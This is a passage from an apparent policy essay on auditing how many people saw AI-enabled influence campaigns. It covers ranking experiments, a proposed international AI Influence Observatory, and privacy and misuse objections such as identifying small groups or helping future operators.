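An auditor could tell these cases apart with records of each stage, but not from the final exposure figures alone. The order of events matters, because a user who followed several of the campaign's accounts before being contacted was probably not exposed through targeting.

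An operation can contact older people more often than younger people without its operator intending to. For example, a program that contacted everyone who used a certain hashtag would do so if older people used the hashtag more. The auditor could compare older and younger users who had used the hashtag equally often. If the difference in contact disappeared, the hashtag would explain it, although the operator might have chosen that hashtag because older people used it.

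The effect of ranking is easier to isolate if the platform has run its own experiments. Platforms often test a new version of a feed on a random group of users before introducing it. If such a test was running during the campaign, comparing exposure in that group with exposure among users who kept the old feed would isolate the new feed's effect. The EU's access rules let researchers request the results, but a summary would probably not mention the campaign, so the auditor would also need the exposure logs of users in both groups.

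### An AI Influence Observatory

Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of academic groups, non-governmental organizations and international institutions that would standardize evidence about influence operations and help others respond faster. Vetted researchers could analyse narrowly defined, privacy-protecting technical data in controlled environments. Journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers would supply other evidence. For severe cross-border cases, an impartial international body could investigate and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use in their own enforcement.

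The strongest argument for an observatory is that the evidence is scattered across companies. An AI developer may know whom an operator wanted to reach, one platform may know who saw the posts, and another may host accounts that nobody has linked to the campaign. A shared standard would also make audits comparable, for example by specifying whether the top 1% means 1% of all users or 1% of those exposed.

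The proposed observatory would have no power of its own to demand data, so it would depend on voluntary cooperation or on laws such as the DSA. Its privacy protections could leave it with too little detail to measure exposure. Reports of suspicious accounts would help with the first step of an audit but would not show who saw those accounts' posts.

Both problems would be smaller if the observatory didn't build a central database. It could publish the audit standard and send platforms verified lists of campaign accounts. Approved researchers could then calculate the results inside each platform's secure environment and release only totals. They still couldn't count the people who saw the campaign on more than one platform without a way to match users, so total reach would remain a range. If 2 million people saw a campaign on one platform and 1 million on another, its reach across the two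 is between 2 and 3 million.

Political independence may be harder to achieve. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms. Some of the operations disclosed in 2026 appear to have been run for governments, which would have an interest in weakening any international body that investigated them. An observatory led by universities and civil society groups in several countries would be harder for one government to control, but platforms could ignore it more easily.

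### Objections to auditing exposure

A record of what someone saw can reveal their politics, religion or health, even if they never posted anything. EU privacy law gives such information special protection. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) emphasize collecting no more personal data than necessary. An audit needs individual counts but not names, so researchers can calculate the three measures in a secure environment and take out only the results. The guidelines also say that platforms should stop collecting data to profile users who have chosen a feed without profiling. An auditor shouldn't ask platforms to infer those users' politics, and would have to rely on a voluntary survey instead.

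An audit's tables can identify people without naming them if the groups are small. If a panel has only 15 heavily exposed members, a table that divides them by age, region and party may leave one person in a cell. Auditors can combine or withhold small cells, and a larger sample protects privacy as well as reducing error.

Measuring exposure among a vulnerable group creates a more serious risk, because the auditor must know who belongs to it. A list of Uyghurs living abroad, with their contacts, would be valuable to the kind of operation that used Claude to look for Uyghurs to recruit as informants. The safest approach is to let people state their own group membership in a donated-data study, involve organizations the group trusts, and delete the links to individuals after the analysis. The sample will usually be smaller and less representative, but the loss of precision is worth accepting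 when a group is at risk of persecution.

An audit could also help the next campaign by showing which communities saw the most, which accounts carried messages between groups and which routes worked. To limit this, auditors can publish results for broad groups, leave out the names of ordinary users who passed messages on, and give detailed findings only to people who can protect those affected. An operator could still learn from a public report that older users were heavily exposed. But operators can already see how people react to their posts, so they would learn relatively little from broad results. They would learn much more from a map of the people who connect communities, so auditors should not release one.

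Schroeder and colleagues warn that people could deliberately report real users as bots to discredit them. They want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated activity, and to have a process for handling mistakes. An audit could also allow for mistakes by counting exposures from disputed accounts separately until someone has reviewed the evidence.

Schroeder and colleagues note that some operators may welcome having their campaigns publicly revealed because it spreads confusion. A headline about thousands of AI accounts could frighten people about a campaign that hardly anyone had seen. An audit reduces this risk if it reports how few people saw the campaign as prominently as who was behind it.
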